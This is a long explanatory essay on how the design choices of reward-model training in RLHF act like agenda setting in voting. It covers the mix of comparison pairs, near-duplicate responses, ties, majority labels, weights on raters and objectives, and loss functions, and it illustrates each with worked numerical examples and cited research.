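| First preferred to third | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% |
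| Second preferred to third | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% |

The second response beats both of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the highest average value, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. The first response beats the third, so there is no cycle.

Now suppose the developer draws the first two responses equally often and varies the share of the third. The Borda scores are:

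| Third response's share of draws | First response | Second response | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.05% | 50.14% | Second |
| 4% | 50.20% | 50.18% | First |
| One third | 52.4% | 50.7% | First |

The third response never wins, but the first beats it by more than the second does. Each extra appearance of the third response therefore helps the first more than it helps the second. The first overtakes the second when the third response's share reaches about 3.7 per cent.

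Shirali and colleagues stress that this happens even with plentiful data and full coverage. If raters compared every pair a billion times, the winner would still depend on the mix of pairs. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It too raises or lowers the probability of each response according to its Borda score.

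The switch between 2 and 4 per cent would barely affect a finished model, because the two scores are almost equal there. In theory, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/penalty), where the penalty sets how strongly the model is held near its starting point. At a share of 4 per cent, the first response scores about 0.0006 higher than the second. Even with a weak penalty of 0.01, that raises its probability relative to the second by only about 6 per cent.

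The effect is much larger when the developer draws all three responses equally often, which looks like the most neutral choice. The first response's reward is then about 0.067 higher than the second's. With a penalty of 0.1, training roughly doubles the first response's probability relative to the second, and with a penalty of 0.01, it multiplies that ratio by more than 800. The model would almost always give the first response, although a majority prefers the second, which also has the higher average value.

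Which response leads also depends on how consistent the raters are. If their choices were noisier, so that a two-point difference in value had the effect that a one-point difference has now, the second response would lead under equal draws, even with the raters' underlying values unchanged.

### What the developer cannot change

A developer can put one response above another only if it does better against at least one member of the pool. In this example, the first response does better than the third against all three:

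| Opponent | First response's share | Third response's share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 42.5% |
| Second | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Third | 57.5% | 50% |

No mix of these responses can rank the third highest. This limit resembles the one the covering relation placed on what a setter with a fixed agenda could get from voters who looked ahead.

Sometimes the mix makes no difference. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equal groups assign values to short, medium and long summaries. The first group gives them 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. The medium summary beats each of the others with 50.3 per cent of the vote, and it leads the Borda count by 0.3 percentage points however often each length appears. Its average value is 1, against 1.33 for each of the others. A critic could still object to this result because hardly anybody is enthusiastic about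 medium summaries, but that would be a fault in the counting method, not the agenda.

The developer cannot reverse the order of two responses by choosing their opponents if a single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the raters' combined choices, because the response with the higher score is then preferred more often against every opponent. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in this case fitting the scores recovers the correct preference shares for every pair that the data cover.

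When no set of scores fits every pair, the model has to get some pairs wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that fitting minimises the average error over the compared pairs, so errors on frequent pairs count more than errors on rare ones. (They measure the error on a pair by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted share is exactly right.) The developer's choice of pairs therefore determines where the model is accurate.

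Each group in the example follows the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, but no single set of scores fits the two groups together. The third response loses to the first by 15 points but to the second by only four. Since the first and second are nearly tied, Bradley–Terry scores would predict that the third loses to both by nearly the same margin. The mismatch comes from the disagreement between the groups.

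Disagreement does not always have this effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are distributed the same way for every response and are independent across responses. This suggests that the choice of pairs matters most on topics where identifiable groups want different things, and least where raters mostly make random mistakes.

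Real reward models compute all scores from one set of parameters instead of setting each score independently, so a change that improves one score alters others. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Luise Ge and others about models that score a response by adding up its weighted features. Such a model can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first, because misordering that pair can improve the fit to the rest of the data. How often the other comparisons appear therefore matters even for a pair on which all raters agree.

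### Where a cycle breaks

When majorities cycle, the choice of pairs can influence the reward model even more. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses Condorcet's three rankings, each held by one group of raters. If the groups are equally large, each majority in the cycle contains two thirds of the raters. If the developer collects data on only two of the three pairs, the reward model follows the majority on those two and contradicts the majority on the third.

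| Pair left out | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

As in the committee's two-round vote, the winner is the option that is never compared with the one that would beat it.

If raters never compare A with C, the model can fit the other two pairs exactly with scores that fall by 0.69 from A to B and by another 0.69 from B to C. The model then predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer A to C, when the true figure is 33 per cent. A developer who tested it only on more comparisons of A with B and B with C would not detect the error.

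The developer does not have to leave out a pair completely to put A first. If raters compare A with C half as often as each of the other pairs, A still comes first, and the model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer A to C. Even independent draws can break the cycle. If the developer makes B twice as common as A or C, A comes first with a Borda score of 54 per cent, because it beats B and is now compared with B more often.

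The Borda theorem no longer applies when some responses are compared mainly with certain others, because each response is then judged against a different set of alternatives. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how much harm this can do as the ratio between the highest average satisfaction a model could have achieved and the average satisfaction that training actually produces. It finds that, for reinforcement learning from human feedback, this ratio has no upper limit in the worst case if developers draw the two responses in each pair in a correlated way. The ratio may be far lower with ordinary data.

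Other training methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, depend much less on how often each pair appears. Nash learning models the preference shares directly instead of reducing them to scores. In its simplest form it produces a maximal lottery, a random choice among responses that no other response or mixture beats on average in majority comparisons. With three equal groups, it gives A, B and C a third of the time each. If the groups make up 40, 30 and 30 per cent of raters, it gives A and C 40 per cent of the time each and B 20 per cent. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, it always gives the second response, because that response is the Condorcet winner.

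*Distortion of AI Alignment* proves that Nash learning achieves close to the best possible worst-case ratio however developers sample the pairs. But Nash learning can give random answers, which is a drawback where people need consistency. Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that avoids this randomness when one group is larger than the others. It trains a "leader" that answers first and a "follower" that tries to improve on the answer. The leader chooses the response that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival. In Condorcet's example, this response is the favourite of the largest group.

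When a user asks for something better, the follower gives the response that a majority prefers to its previous answer. A user who asks twice will therefore see all three responses, including their favourite. Three random draws from the maximal lottery for equal groups would include that favourite only 70 per cent of the time.

Both methods need a reliable estimate of the preference share for every relevant pair. If raters never compare A with C, a preference model has to extrapolate the share for that pair, and the developer's omission of the pair again affects the result.

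### How developers choose pairs

Developers often choose pairs to make training efficient. In Best-of-N sampling, a common method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a person or another model picks the best. The developer then pairs the best response with the worst, or with a random one from the rest.

When the developer pairs the best of N responses with the worst and N is large, the reward model learns a lot about the best and worst responses and little about those in between. If N is eight, for example, a response of exactly median quality enters the data only if it beats all seven others or loses to all seven, which happens one time in 64.

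Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse the trade-off in choosing N in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. A larger N widens the gap in quality within each pair, making each label more informative, but it leaves fewer comparisons that link responses of middling quality. They recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap. They also advise developers to expand the pool with responses that fall between those the model will most need to tell apart.

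This is sensible advice if there is one underlying standard of quality. Pukdee and colleagues assume there is, and prove that the best scores then preserve the true ranking when the developer draws the rejected response independently. Pairing the best response with either a random one or the worst one from the same batch approaches this result as N grows. But if raters want different things, decisions the developer makes for efficiency also affect whose preferences prevail.

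So developers can influence the result as an agenda setter does, without intending a particular outcome. The man who wrote the flying club's agenda knew which fleet he wanted, but a developer who increases N to save money may not know which responses the change will favour, and its effects could vary widely across thousands of prompts. Such influence is a reason to examine the procedure, but it is not evidence of manipulation.

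Deliberate steering would still be easier for a developer than it was in the flying club, which could not repeat its meeting. The developer can estimate the preference shares, at least roughly, from the comparisons. If the developer dislikes a result, they can give some pairs more weight, refit the scores and see what changes, without asking the raters anything more.

The comparison with a committee's agenda is also imperfect because a committee votes on a fixed list, while a language model can produce an almost endless range of responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an argument by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that this makes voting theory an awkward fit, especially as the model changes while developers collect data. This difference probably increases the developer's influence. If the developer draws new pairs from the updated model, each round of training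 helps set the agenda for the next, because responses that did well become more common.

### Near-duplicate responses

A pool can also become lopsided without anyone choosing its proportions. Language models tend to give the same few answers in slightly different words, and each version acts as an extra entry on the agenda. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer depends on how the developer generates and filters responses as well as on what people want.

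Voting theorists call such options clones, and they have long known that clones can change the winner of a Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that they can do the same to a reward model. In their example, three groups of raters hold these rankings:

- 40 per cent: a, b, c
- 30 per cent: c, a, b
- 30 per cent: b, c, a

Raters choose with some noise. They pick their first choice over their second at odds of ten to one, and their second over their third at the same odds. The developer then adds an exact copy of c.

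| Response | Borda score before | Borda score after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| b | 50.0% | 53.5% |
| c | 47.0% | 47.8% |

Adding a copy of c makes b the winner, because 64 per cent of raters prefer b to c and only 45 per cent prefer a to c. Adding copies of a response can therefore benefit a different response.

These preferences form a majority cycle, but clones can change which response leads even without one. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, suppose the pool contains 24 versions of the first response, 24 of the second and one of the third. The third makes up about 2 per cent of the pool, so the second response leads. If the language model happens to produce one more version of the third, the third's share rises to 4 per cent and the first response takes the lead.

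Procaccia and colleagues also tested the problem with generated text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to act as raters with different tastes. The largest group, 40 per cent, really liked romance, was mildly interested in art and very uninterested in food. The other two groups, 30 per cent each, had tastes that completed a majority cycle. One dataset drew on the three subjects equally, and another added descriptions of restaurants, which are similar to descriptions of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

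Romance received the highest average score with the first dataset and art with the second, as the theory predicts. If raters always followed their stated interests, 70 per cent would prefer art to food but only 40 per cent would prefer romance to food, so extra descriptions of food would favour art.

The experiment shows that the effect can occur in a neural network trained on text, as well as in exact formulas. It gives little evidence of how often this happens, because the raters were simulated and the preferences were chosen to make clones matter. Procaccia and colleagues note that real answers to a request to describe Paris might not divide so neatly by subject.

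### Giving crowded responses less weight

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to merge. Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting the responses instead. Their method represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool, so responses in a crowded area divide the surrounding space among them. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights.

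They illustrate this with a square with sides of length one. Three responses lie at the bottom left, bottom right and top right corners. The developer then adds a near-duplicate of the top right response, a tenth of the way along the top edge from that corner.

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Bottom right | 25.0% | 24.0% |
| Top right | 37.5% | 2.5% |
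| Near-duplicate of top right | – | 39.5% |

The two similar responses have a combined weight of 42 per cent, up from 37.5 per cent for the original alone. Without the correction, their share of the pool would have risen from a third to a half. As the duplicate moves closer to the original, the combined weight returns to 37.5 per cent. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted scores also return to their values before the duplicate was added, if raters value similar responses similarly and the data show the true preference shares. In the Paris experiment, the weighted scores for the three subjects were roughly the same with and without the restaurants.

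A maximal lottery only partly solves this problem. According to Halpern and colleagues, exact copies do not affect the lottery, but near-duplicates can, however close they are to the original.

The weighted method still ranks responses by a Borda score, but it replaces the mix that the developer happened to collect with one based on similarity. To measure similarity, someone has to choose how to turn text into points, how to measure the distance between them, and what counts as the whole space. Procaccia and colleagues used an OpenAI model to produce the points and a high-dimensional cube as the space. They got similar results with other choices of space, but they say other weighting schemes would work too.

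The choice can decide which response wins. Suppose a, b and c from the cloning example lie at the bottom left, bottom right and top right of the square, with no duplicates. Their weights are 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent, and a wins with a weighted Borda score of 51.6 per cent to b's 50.0. If the developer decides that the feature on the vertical axis matters twice as much and doubles the square's height, the weights become 28, 25 and 47 per cent. Then b wins with 52.6 per cent to a's 51.2, even though the responses, the raters and their choices have not changed.

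With real text, choosing a similarity measure means deciding which differences between answers are important. A measure based mainly on subject matter would treat a blunt and a gentle version of the same advice as near-duplicates, so they would share a single response's weight, while a measure sensitive to tone would give each version more weight.

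## How weights, ties and label processing change the winner

After choosing the pairs and collecting the answers, a developer still has to turn the answers into scores by deciding which ones to keep, how much each one counts and what formula to fit. Each decision can change which response comes first, even if no rater's opinion changes.

### Majority labels

Suppose 100 raters rank three responses to a prompt:

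- 45 raters: a, b, c
- 10 raters: a, c, b
- 45 raters: b, c, a

Majorities prefer a to b and a to c, each by 55 to 45, and b to c by 90 to 10. There is no cycle, and a is the Condorcet winner.

| Response | Average share of the vote (Borda) | Majority contests won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 2 |
| b | 67.5% | 1 |
| c | 27.5% | 0 |

If the developer trains on every answer and each pair comes up equally often, the scores rank the answers by Borda count, which puts b first. Its score is about 0.36 points higher than a's, so the reward model predicts that 59 per cent of raters prefer b to a, but only 45 per cent do. With a penalty of 0.1, training would multiply b's probability relative to a's by about 37.

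Halpern and colleagues observe that many prominent projects instead keep only the majority's choice on each pair, because they regard minority answers as noise. Every share then becomes either 100 per cent or zero, so a response's average share is the proportion of contests it wins. Fitting the same model to these labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks response a first.

Discarding the minority answers makes sense if they are mistakes, but if raters want different things, the developer is choosing between two ideas of a good response. Only 10 raters rank b last, while 45 rank a last. The Borda count gives b credit for this, but a 55 to 45 win produces the same majority label as a 90 to 10 win.

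Majority labels also make the result depend on close votes. If six of the first 45 raters swapped a and b, b would beat a by 51 to 49 and take first place. With full shares, the same change would only raise b's average from 67.5 to 70.5 per cent.

Majority labels, however, remove some of the power of choosing pairs. In the earlier example from Shirali and colleagues, the first response overtook the Condorcet winner once the third response appeared often enough. With majority labels, a Condorcet winner stays first whatever the mix of pairs, as long as raters compare it with every rival. The mix can then change the winner only if majority preferences form a cycle.

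### Small panels and single labels

All of this assumes that the majority on each pair matches the majority of all 100 raters, but real panels are much smaller. Suppose the developer sends each pair to many random panels of three and keeps each panel's majority choice. A panel prefers a to b about 57 per cent of the time and b to c about 97 per cent of the time. The average shares are then 57 per cent for a and 70 per cent for b, so b still wins. For a to overtake b, the panels would need at least 19 members. Using the best of three can therefore give a result much closer to the Borda count than to majority rule, even though the developer may think of it as majority rule.

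Often only one person judges each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why training on human feedback works well in practice although it violates so many conditions from voting theory. They prove that if each pair has at most one label, and one response beats all the others, that response gets the highest score, because raising the score of a response that has won every comparison always improves the fit. This holds even if the labels contain cycles among the other responses. When a pair has several labels, they recommend using the majority label.

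However, the winner in this theorem is the Condorcet winner of the labels, which may not be the Condorcet winner of the raters. Suppose the developer picks one of the 100 raters at random for each of the three pairs.

| What the three labels show | Chance |
|---|---|
| a beats both others | 30% |
| b beats both others | 41% |
| c beats both others | 5% |
| A cycle | 25% |

(The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) So b is more likely than a to win both of its comparisons, although a majority of raters prefers a. If the developer repeats this over thousands of similar prompts, a reward model that can't distinguish the prompts will average the labels, which results in the Borda count again. The theorem describes well what happens to a fixed set of labels, but it doesn't show that the model finds what most people want.

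### Ties

Raters often see no real difference between two responses. Suppose a developer wants to compare an existing answer, a polished version of it and a complete rewrite. A hundred raters judge each pair:

- Polished version against existing answer: 32 prefer the polished version, 8 prefer the existing answer and 60 see no difference.
- Rewrite against existing answer: 70 prefer the rewrite and 30 prefer the existing answer.
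- Polished version against rewrite: 50 prefer each.

The winner depends on what the developer does with the 60 undecided raters.

| Treatment of ties | Polished version's share against existing answer | Rewrite's share against existing answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 80% | 70% | Polished version |
| Count half for each side | 62% | 70% | Rewrite |
| Force a choice, and the undecided split evenly | 62% | 70% | Rewrite |
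| Force a choice, and 45 of the 60 pick the polished version | 77% | 70% | Polished version |

Dropping ties discards the evidence that the polished version is barely different from the original. It also leaves only 40 comparisons of that pair, which reduces the pair's influence on the fit. The polished version still comes out slightly ahead. Counting each tie as half a win for each version, the convention that Halpern and colleagues give, keeps the evidence that the two are close.

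A forced choice makes the result depend on how raters with no preference choose. They might pick the longer response, or whichever appears first on the screen. Here the polished version wins if at least 39 of the 60 undecided raters choose it.

Majority labels also produce ties. The polished version and the rewrite both beat the existing answer but split the vote 50–50 against each other, so the winner depends entirely on how the developer breaks the tie. Xiao and colleagues remark in a footnote that ties "can be resolved arbitrarily", which is harmless in a proof but would let an arbitrary rule pick the winner here.

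Forced choices also make indifference look like conflict. The vote splits about 50–50 both when nobody cares which of two responses they get and when half the raters love one response and half love the other. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases. They describe recent research showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out what types of rater there are. Other researchers use how long raters take to answer as a clue to how strongly they feel.

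A developer might discard disputed pairs. Among the 100 raters in the first example, a rule that kept only pairs with at least 80 per cent agreement would keep b against c and discard both comparisons involving a. The reward model would then have no direct data on a, the response that 55 raters like best, and would have to extrapolate its score from other responses.

### How much each rater counts

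The usual training loss adds up the errors on every comparison. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026), each rater contributes a list of pairs to this sum, so a rater with a longer list has more influence.

In the first example, suppose the 55 raters who put a first judge 10 pairs each and the other 45 judge 15 each, spread evenly over the three pairs. The larger group supplies 550 labels and the smaller one 675. If the developer pools the labels before taking majorities, a gets 45 per cent of the labels against both b and c. It falls from first place to last because the raters who ranked it lower judged more pairs each.

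The developer could divide each rater's influence by the number of pairs they judged. Somebody who judged three pairs would then count as much as somebody who judged 3,000, although three answers are much weaker evidence of a person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions another approach, Median-of-MLEs, which Kleine Buening and colleagues designed to limit what raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. Taking a median of separate estimates for each rater would also stop one prolific rater from dominating.

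Weighting raters equally may still not give users equal influence, because a small group of raters has to represent a much larger population. If the developer knows that one kind of user is scarce among the raters, giving extra weight to raters of that kind would make the totals more representative. But the developer has to decide which differences between people matter, such as age, country or language, and each choice could favour a different response.

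### How much each objective counts

Developers may also collect separate judgments about helpfulness and safety, then add the two scores. Suppose 73 per cent of raters find a full answer more helpful than a refusal, and 95 per cent find the refusal safer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the full answer leads by 1.0 point on helpfulness and the refusal leads by 2.9 on safety. The refusal wins if the two scores have equal weight, and the full answer wins only if helpfulness has at least about three times the weight of safety.

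Even with equal weights, safety has more influence here than the other objective, because the raters agree more about safety and this makes the safety gap larger. If only 80 per cent found the refusal safer, the gap would shrink to 1.4 points and the full answer would need only 1.4 times the weight to win. Clearer instructions to the safety raters could therefore make the model refuse more often, even if the developer did not change the weights.

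Adding scores can also rule out a compromise. Suppose three responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 2 |
| Partial answer | 6 | 5 |
| Refusal | 3 | 9 |

The full answer wins if helpfulness has more than about 54 per cent of the total weight, and the refusal wins if it has less. No weights make the partial answer win. A developer who judged each response by its worse score would choose the partial answer, whose worse score is 5, compared with 2 and 3 for the others.

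In methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a written list of principles guides the comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each of these principles as a voter, so doubling a principle's weight has the same effect as giving it two votes.

### Assumptions about noise

The Bradley–Terry formula assumes a certain amount of inconsistency in raters' choices. If the developer assumes twice as much for every rater, all the fitted scores double and their order stays the same. Other assumptions about inconsistency can reverse the order.

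One assumption is that raters sometimes guess at random. With the 100 raters and no guessing, b leads a. If the developer assumes that raters guess 60 per cent of the time, a leads b by about half a point. Guessing at that rate would keep every share between 30 and 70 per cent, so the model cannot represent b's 90 to 10 win over c and treats it much like a 70 to 30 win. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that b's lead depends on how much weight the formula gives to lopsided results.

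A more realistic assumption is that some groups are more reliable than others. Suppose 60 crowd workers prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one by 40 to 20, while 40 specialists prefer the gentle answer by 27 to 13. The blunt answer leads overall by 53 to 47. But if the developer assumes that the specialists' choices are half as noisy, each specialist's choice counts twice as much when the two scores are close, and the gentle answer gets the higher score. This is sensible if the specialists are better at spotting factual errors, but if they only have different tastes, it gives them extra votes.

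### How a unanimous preference can lose

A reward model that adds up weighted features can score one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss or many similar losses.

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and four responses:

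| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score, relative to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 20 | 1.82 |
| b | 30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 8 | 3 | −0.03 |

Eighty per cent of raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses a, b, d, c. The other 20 per cent want as little detail as possible and rank them d, c, b, a. Everybody prefers d to c, but the best-fitting model gives c the higher score.

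The model has only two weights, which apply to all six pairs. Five of the pairs are disputed, and in each of them the responses differ by at least 20 points of detail. The best fit to those pairs makes a point of detail worth about 2.3 times as much as a point of warmth. The model therefore ranks d below c, because d has two fewer points of detail and only three more points of warmth. More weight on warmth could put d above c, but it would also favour a, which has the most warmth, and the model already predicts that 86 per cent of raters prefer a to c when only 80 per cent do. Less weight on detail would worsen the fit for b against c, where the model's prediction is already too low.

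Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to spending a limited budget. When raters disagree, large differences in score worsen the model's fit because they make the minority's choices look very unlikely. This limits how much scores can differ, and in the best fit, that limited difference goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. A small difference in features may have no effect on the score, even if everyone agrees about it.

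A more flexible model does not always prevent the failure. Hollender and Kraiczy show that it can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also find that, under suitable assumptions, a linear model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons point equally in every direction of the feature space and all involve differences of the same size. Real data will rarely meet these conditions, and even when they do, the model can still contradict a consistent majority ranking.

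Ge and colleagues prove that training a linear model on majority labels, which record only the majority's choice on each pair, makes it follow the majority ranking whenever one exists and the features can express it. But every linear method that uses only these labels can still violate a unanimous preference, because it treats a 51–49 vote the same as a 100–0 vote.

Ge and colleagues propose a method that uses both kinds of information. It first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. From the remaining rankings that the features allow, it gives first place to the response with the most majority wins, then fills each lower place in the same way. The developer needs only the majority's choice on each pair and which pairs everyone agrees on, not complete rankings from the raters.

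All these results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Unanimity is rare among many raters, although it is more likely among three or four principles. Many developers also train the features together with the final scores, and the linear model leaves this out.

The choice of features also determines which responses can have different scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which three responses form a majority cycle. A model with only one feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third, so it must score them equally, although two thirds of raters prefer the third. Adding a second feature allows different scores for the two, but the model then has to fit the whole cycle, which no set of scores can do. In the paper's experiments, which included three real preference datasets,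 a medium number of features often gave the best fit.

### Loss functions that match a voting rule

Developers usually choose a loss function because it trains well, and that choice also determines the voting rule. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, start from the voting rule and design a loss to match it.

One of their losses imitates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. Among the 100 raters, the ranking a, b, c contradicts 100 of the 300 judgments, and b, a, c contradicts 110. The first of these is the best possible, so a wins. When a rater prefers y to z, the two losses are

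Bradley–Terry: log(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Soft Kemeny: σ(−(r(y) − r(z)) / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the second loss changes near a tie. If the scores contradict the rater by 2 points, the Bradley–Terry loss is 2.1, and if they contradict the rater by 10 points, it is 10. With τ equal to 1, the soft Kemeny loss is 0.88 in the first case and almost exactly 1 in the second. It therefore comes close to counting contradictions, without regard to their size.

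An and colleagues tested their losses on artificial preferences among five, seven or nine options. The Bradley–Terry loss often failed to choose the Condorcet winner when the preferences came from a mixture of groups, while the soft Kemeny loss always chose it. A third loss, meant to imitate the Copeland rule, usually found the Copeland winner but was unreliable when contests were close. These tests gave each option its own score, so they do not show how the losses would perform in a large language model.

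An and colleagues prove that the Copeland version follows the majority on any single pair. When pairs conflict, however, a 90 to 10 vote affects the scores more than a 55 to 45 vote, although the Copeland rule would count the two equally. The loss also needs a penalty on large differences between scores to stop the scores from growing without limit. If the developer makes that penalty strong and raters compare every pair equally often, the scores stay so close together that they follow the Borda count, and b wins again with the 100 raters.

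## Whether designers decide more than raters do

In most of the examples so far, researchers invented the raters' preferences to show that a developer's choices can change the winner. Finding out how often this happens requires real preferences. Shirali and colleagues took theirs from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

### How often the mix of pairs matters

In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. Shirali and colleagues divided them into Republicans (45 per cent), Democrats (48 per cent) and people who leaned towards neither party or refused to say (7 per cent). Each person picked one answer from a list, so the researchers had to estimate how often people would have preferred one answer to another if shown only those two. They assumed that if twice as many members of a group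 picked one answer as another, a member of that group would prefer the more popular one two times out of three.

When every answer was equally common in the comparisons, "not too likely" won the Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite, had the highest average value. Changing the comparison distribution by a distance of 0.2 moved "not too likely" out of first place.

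They measured the change by total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

The distance is the proportion of draws that moves from some answers to others. If four answers each make up 25 per cent of the draws, raising one to 45 per cent and cutting another to 5 per cent gives a distance of 0.2. The change from 2 to 4 per cent that switched the winner in the researchers' invented example is a distance of only 0.02.

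Shirali and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, leaving out questions with fewer than three answers. For each question they looked for the smallest shift away from equal shares that would reverse the order of any two answers.

| Effect of changing the mix | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking stays the same | 1,213 | 80% |
| The ranking changes, but not the top answer | 170 | 11% |
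| The top answer changes | 136 | 9% |

In half of the 306 questions where the ranking could change, a distance of less than 0.23 was enough.

These results count against the idea that designers usually decide. On four fifths of the questions, a developer could not have reordered any of the answers, even with a mix that almost left some answers out. The Borda ranking also matched the ranking by average value on most questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is because the political groups often gave very similar answers.

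They call a shift of 0.23 modest, which is debatable. With five equally common answers, it is more than enough to remove one. It is also the smallest shift that changes the result, so an accidental imbalance of the same size might have no effect. But real pools of responses can easily be this lopsided. If a language model writes four different answers and then two paraphrases of one of them, that answer makes up half the pool, and the distance from equal shares is 0.25.

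Survey answers are also an imperfect substitute for AI responses. People's answers to the car question describe their own plans, and nobody has to choose one answer for everybody. The analysis leaves out differences of opinion within each party, which may make the rankings look more stable than they are. Because Pew wrote the lists of answers, the results can't show what would have happened with other lists.

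A more direct test would ask the same people to judge two different sets of pairs and train a separate reward model on each set of judgments. The studies closest to this design did not use human raters. Pásztor and colleagues calculated what happens when one pair is missing from a three-way cycle, and in the experiment with descriptions of Paris, a language model supplied the judgments. To compare the influence of designers with that of raters, researchers would also have to keep the pairs fixed and change the raters.

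### Are cycles among raters inevitable?

Because the choice of pairs can matter more when majorities cycle, it is important to know how often raters' preferences do so. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle (assuming no ties). They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. If at least three raters each hold a random ranking of n responses,

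P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

More responses create more chances for a cycle. With three raters and three responses, the chance of a cycle is one in 18. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one forms a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44 per cent. With 300 responses there are 100 groups, and the chance is over 99 per cent.

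Random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed limits, cycles still become almost certain.

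A cycle among bad responses may not matter if one response beats all the others. But Liu and colleagues show that such a response, called a Condorcet winner, also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three raters, and almost as fast as 1/n with a large panel. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of every other. Each rater then has a 10 in 11 chance of preferring it to any given rival, and a panel of three will prefer the rival only 2.3 per cent of the time. Against 1,000 rivals, the favourite will still lose to about 23 on average.

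Under the Luce model, most people prefer whichever of two responses has the higher weight, so the majority preferences of the whole population follow the weights and contain no cycle. A small panel can still produce a cycle because it is an unreliable sample. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three raters will produce a cycle about 2.5 per cent of the time, while 101 raters will do so less than once in a million. When there are very many responses, some have nearly equal weights, and even a large panel will put a few of them in the wrong order.

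The model also assumes that knowing how a rater compares two responses doesn't help predict how they would compare two others. But real responses resemble one another, and a rater who likes one short response will probably like others. Suppose every rater has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it. These preferences are single-peaked, so the majority preferences of an odd number of raters will never form a cycle, however many responses there are.

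Real raters may not even have consistent rankings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that individual raters gave to very similar prompts and responses, and counts a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. The typical rater was regularly inconsistent by this standard. Liu and colleagues think human irrationality strengthens the case against reward models, but if a cycle comes from careless answers, a method that faithfully reproduces the cycle also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

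According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper about assembling a large preference dataset, cycles typically come from near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of raters who disagree. Only the last closely resembles Riker's problem. Cycles among near-ties do little harm because the answers are about equally acceptable.

Judging how common each kind is requires counting them, which is impossible with many datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, raters compared two responses to a prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. The low rate of cycles in elections is only weak evidence about AI raters, because each election had few candidates, while a language model can write thousands of responses.

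### Choosing by lottery

If every response loses to some other response, a majority will prefer an alternative to any response that a method always gives. A maximal lottery instead picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the lottery on average.

In Condorcet's three-way cycle, each majority is two to one. The winner's share is therefore two thirds and the loser's one third, a margin of one third. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) sets out the margins like this:

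| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
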